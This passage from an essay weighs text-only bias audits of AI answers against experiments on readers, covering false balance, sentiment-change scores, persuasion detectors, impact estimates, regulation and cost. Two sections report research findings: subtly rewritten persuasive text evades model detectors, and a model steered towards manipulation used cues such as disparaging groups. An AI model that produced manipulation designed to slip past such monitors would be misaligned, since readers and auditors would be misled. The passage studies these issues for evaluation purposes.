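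The rewrite may have worked partly by changing the claims. Saying that people view a policy as permitting discrimination is a weaker claim than saying that the policy permits it. When other conservatives compared the reframed headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38% of comparisons, against 24% for the milder rewrites.

All four ratings are about the headline or the reader's openness to it. Feroz and Kunst didn't ask whether participants thought the policy permitted discrimination, so their experiments can't show whether either rewrite changed that belief. A conservative who trusts the reframed headline more might also be more willing to accept its criticism of Trump, so the version that seems less biased could be more persuasive.

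### Equal space for unequal evidence

OpenAI's grader marks an answer down for covering one side of an issue and neglecting others. But covering both sides can also mislead, as Koehler (2016) found in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* Participants saw a table counting how many economists on a panel agreed with a statement, disagreed or were uncertain. In other experiments, the table counted film critics' verdicts. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read a real comment from one expert on each side and knew how the researcher had chosen the comments.

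Participants who read the comments thought the experts agreed less. They distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts largely agreed and questions that divided them. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

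Participants read only accurate information, including the exact count of experts on each side. An audit that rewards covering both sides would score the version with comments higher, even though it left people with a less accurate picture of expert opinion. The comments did add information, and a good argument from a dissenter might justify doubting the majority, but it doesn't justify misjudging the majority's size. Koehler measured only what participants thought the experts believed, so the participants' own opinions may not have changed.

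Stating the consensus more forcefully may help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasizing that experts agree on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny it. This fits Koehler's result if the statement reduces the distortion without removing it.

### A score that ignores direction

A score can also detect a real change in the text without showing which way the change will influence readers. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label texts and their AI summaries as positive, neutral or negative. Their score, the share of summaries whose label differed from the original's, averaged 21.86% across four models and two sources, Amazon reviews and news interviews. They assumed that these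 changes influence people but had not yet tested this.

A peer reviewer called this the biggest problem with a revised version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). In reply, the researchers reported the shopping experiment described earlier, with its purchase rates of 84% for summaries and 52% for original reviews. According to the reply, they chose original reviews that were neutral or negative and summaries that a model had wrongly made positive. People who read these summaries would also pay 4.5% more for the same product.

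The experiment tested only one of the changes that the score counts, and an uncommon one. In the preprint, about 20% of summaries of Amazon reviews changed the review's sentiment, but only about 4% made it positive. If each of the summaries in that 4% raised the purchase rate by 32 percentage points, the average rate across all summaries would rise by little more than one point.

Other changes probably put buyers off, including the most common one, which turned a positive review into a neutral summary. For three of the four models, about 7% of summaries were more favourable than the original review and about 8% were less favourable. The fourth model made reviews less favourable far more often than it made them more favourable. The net effect on sales could therefore be close to zero or even negative, although individual shoppers would still be misled. The reviewer also asked what rate of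 change would be a problem, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that nobody knows.

### Could a better score predict the effect?

Critics of reader experiments can fairly blame these failures on crude scores. Text-only audits can do better than counting sentiment labels, and some features of a text do predict its effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for most of the variation in persuasiveness between groups.

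*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines, too many for any experiment to test separately. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of whether a story would discourage people from getting vaccinated was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk. Any competent grader could score a text for that, but the researchers needed experiments on people to learn that it predicts the effect. New experiments would be needed to check whether it also does so for other subjects or for AI answers.

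A score may also stop working when writing style changes. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite persuasive news articles, social media posts and online arguments. They then tested whether the same models could tell persuasive texts from others. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most persuasive texts and raises few false alarms.

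| How a model produced the text | Change in F1 compared with human texts |
|---|---|
| Freely, from a short factual summary | 9.75% higher |
| Rewritten to persuade more strongly | 5.33% higher |
| Paraphrased | 0.67% lower |
| Rewritten to make persuasion subtler | 20.42% lower |

The pattern was the same in six languages and for all four detectors. Models evidently recognize obvious persuasion most easily. This is a problem for audits if companies train models to avoid whatever a grader penalizes, because the training might remove the obvious signs and leave the influence. However, the experiment didn't measure whether the subtle texts changed anyone's beliefs. If the rewriting also made them less persuasive, some of the missed texts may have been harmless. The detectors also had no examples to learn from, and training on subtle texts would probably improve them.

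Human raters can catch some bias that automated detectors miss. *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikhani, 2025) compared the two on AI-assisted news and reported patterns of bias that existing automated methods miss. Because this evidence is about perceived bias, it is a better reason to add human raters to an audit than to measure readers' beliefs.

Text scores also have advantages over reader experiments. An auditor can run the same 1,350 pairs of prompts on every new version of a model and see at once whether the new version is worse. If one answer in ten thousand is outrageous, a computer that scores all ten thousand has a good chance of finding it, while an experiment on 40 answers almost certainly won't include it. An auditor can also score a dangerously misleading answer without showing it to anyone.

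### Small effects on many people

Any effects on readers that text scores miss may be too small to worry about. In Shu and colleagues' history experiment, GPT-4o's default summaries had only a small effect on readers (Cohen's d = 0.14), and the effects of persuasive AI conversations fade over the following months.

Allen and colleagues show why a small effect can still matter. They measure the impact of a set of stories by multiplying each story's effect by its audience and adding up the results:

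$$\text{impact} = \sum_i n_i e_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people who saw story $i$ and $e_i$ is its average effect on their intention to get vaccinated. Suppose a false story lowers that intention by 2 points among 10,000 viewers, and a true but alarming one lowers it by 0.2 points among 10 million. The false story is ten times as harmful per viewer, but the true one has 100 times the total effect.

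Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged ones, but far fewer people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the flagged stories had 46 times less impact than unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, cites a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, over six times the views of all flagged content combined.

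The study shows that checking individual texts can miss most of the total effect when the check ignores both audience size and what readers infer. It doesn't test bias audits, since fact-checkers look for falsehoods. The estimate also multiplies small effects by huge audiences, which magnifies any error in those effects, and it covers people's intentions to get vaccinated, not how many people did.

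No single AI answer reaches 50 million people, but a model could give the same emphasis in nearly all its answers to a popular question. Suppose a million people ask about Drug X, and answers that open with the benefit raise their belief by 3 points. If their beliefs would otherwise average 50, with a standard deviation of 22.5, about 53,000 more of them will think the drug does more good than harm. If the average would otherwise be 80, about 20,000 more will.

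This calculation assumes the tilt is consistent. If the model opens with strokes half the time and with bleeding the other half, patients' average belief may be the same as after a neutral answer. Some individuals will still make a different choice because of randomness in how the model wrote its answer. The calculation also matters less for decisions people make months later, after the effect has faded, than for those they make the same day.

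### Which shifts are wrong?

A good answer can also greatly change what readers believe, so we need a standard for judging when a change is wrong. At least three standards are plausible.

One standard is accuracy, or whether the AI's answer brings readers' beliefs closer to the evidence. This works well when the facts are known, such as how many economists agree or how many people in a hundred have a serious bleed on Drug X. It doesn't help decide how much a patient should mind a bleed compared with a stroke.

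Another standard is symmetry. A researcher could have the model write about the same policy twice, once as a Republican proposal and once as a Democratic one, and show each answer to different readers. If the answer lowers support for the Republican version by 4 points and for the Democratic version by 1, the model is treating like cases differently, even if every sentence is true. But symmetry is a good standard only when the evidence on both sides is similar. It produces false balance on questions where nearly all experts agree.

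The last is autonomy, meaning that an answer should influence readers only through what they would accept as reasons. Few patients would count the sentence about strokes coming first as a reason to take a drug. Readers of both Drug X answers may know the correct figures, so the answers can pass a test of accuracy and still fail this one. Telling readers about the influence may not remove it, because Koehler's participants knew how he had selected the comments and were still influenced by them.

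These standards can conflict. A true and moving story about a patient who died of a preventable disease might bring readers' beliefs about a vaccine closer to the evidence, but do so more by frightening them than by informing them. A reader experiment can measure how far beliefs moved and often whether they became more accurate, but people still have to decide which standard matters most.

### What two public rules look at

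The European Union's AI Act, whose bans began to apply in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An ordinary answer that happens to open with the risk of bleeding and lowers belief in a drug by a few points would almost certainly not meet these conditions. If a regulator wanted to show that a technique had distorted behaviour, a score of the text would be weak evidence, and a randomized comparison would be much better.

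The US federal rules mainly cover model outputs and how developers produce them. A July 2025 executive order and December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company could try to show that it complies with documents and a text-only audit, without measuring what readers believe.

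### The cost of asking readers

Reader experiments are quick and fairly cheap. Feroz and Kunst paid participants £1.50 each for a first experiment that took 13 minutes on average, and collected all responses within about 16 hours. Larger experiments can be quick too. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to different kinds of AI advice, or none. The team recruited them in August 2025 and published the results in September.

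The table multiplies the £1.50 payment by the sample sizes needed to compare one pair of answers. It assumes an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a correlation of 0.8 between readers' answers to a question asked beforehand and their final beliefs. Recruitment fees and staff time would be extra.

| True effect (Cohen's d) | Readers needed | Payments to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 580 | £870 |
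| 0.05 | about 4,500 | £6,800 |
| 0.02 | about 28,200 | £42,300 |

The argument against text-only audits is that tiny effects matter when audiences are huge, but such effects are also expensive to detect. A large AI company can easily spend £42,300 on one question about voting or vaccines, but not on every question its users ask, and few academics could afford to spend that much even once.

The company can learn more from the same budget by estimating an average effect over many pairs. If it spreads 28,200 readers across 500 pairs, it can detect a small tilt that most pairs share, provided the effects don't differ too much between pairs. It will learn little about any single pair. Estimating this average seems the best use of reader experiments, with text scores used for everything else.

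### Scoring the same answers both ways

The most direct way to find out how much text-only audits miss is to score a set of answers and measure how those same answers affect readers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes close to this. The study used one model to look for manipulative cues in another model's responses during conversations about public policy. The first model flagged cues in 30.3% of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the second towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. The researchers then compared the cues with changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour.

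Belief change was more common where the model disparaged other groups or made people doubt their environment, and less common where it appealed to fear or guilt. An auditor who only counted cues would therefore combine some associated with more influence and some associated with less. But the researchers didn't randomize the cues. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt more when participants were already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they weren't. The study also concerns manipulation, which is more extreme than a difference in emphasis between two accurate answers.

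A cleaner test for framing would go like this:

1. Take a random sample of questions that people really ask, and generate two accurate answers to each, with fact-checkers confirming every claim.
2. Score all the answers with several audits, and record the scores before any reader sees the texts. Keep the pairs with similar scores, since those are the ones where an audit could miss something.
3. Randomly assign readers to one answer from each pair, and measure their beliefs before and after.
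4. Compare the difference in scores with the reader effect for each pair, and contact some readers again weeks later.

With 100 pairs and 290 readers for each answer, the test needs 58,000 readings, or 5,800 people if each reads about ten unrelated topics. Paying them £1.50 each would cost £8,700, but full answers take longer to read than headlines, so two or three times that amount is more realistic.

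Even a perfect text score wouldn't match the measured effects exactly, because the measurements are noisy. If the true effects vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1 in Cohen's d, the highest expected correlation is about 0.9. A text score with a correlation near 0.9 could replace reader experiments for similar questions. If the correlation were only 0.3, the score would account for about a tenth of the variation in true effects.

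The test should also report how many of the pairs that passed the audit had a reader effect above a threshold chosen in advance, such as d = 0.1. A company could then estimate how many of its own approved answers have effects that large and decide whether that number is acceptable.
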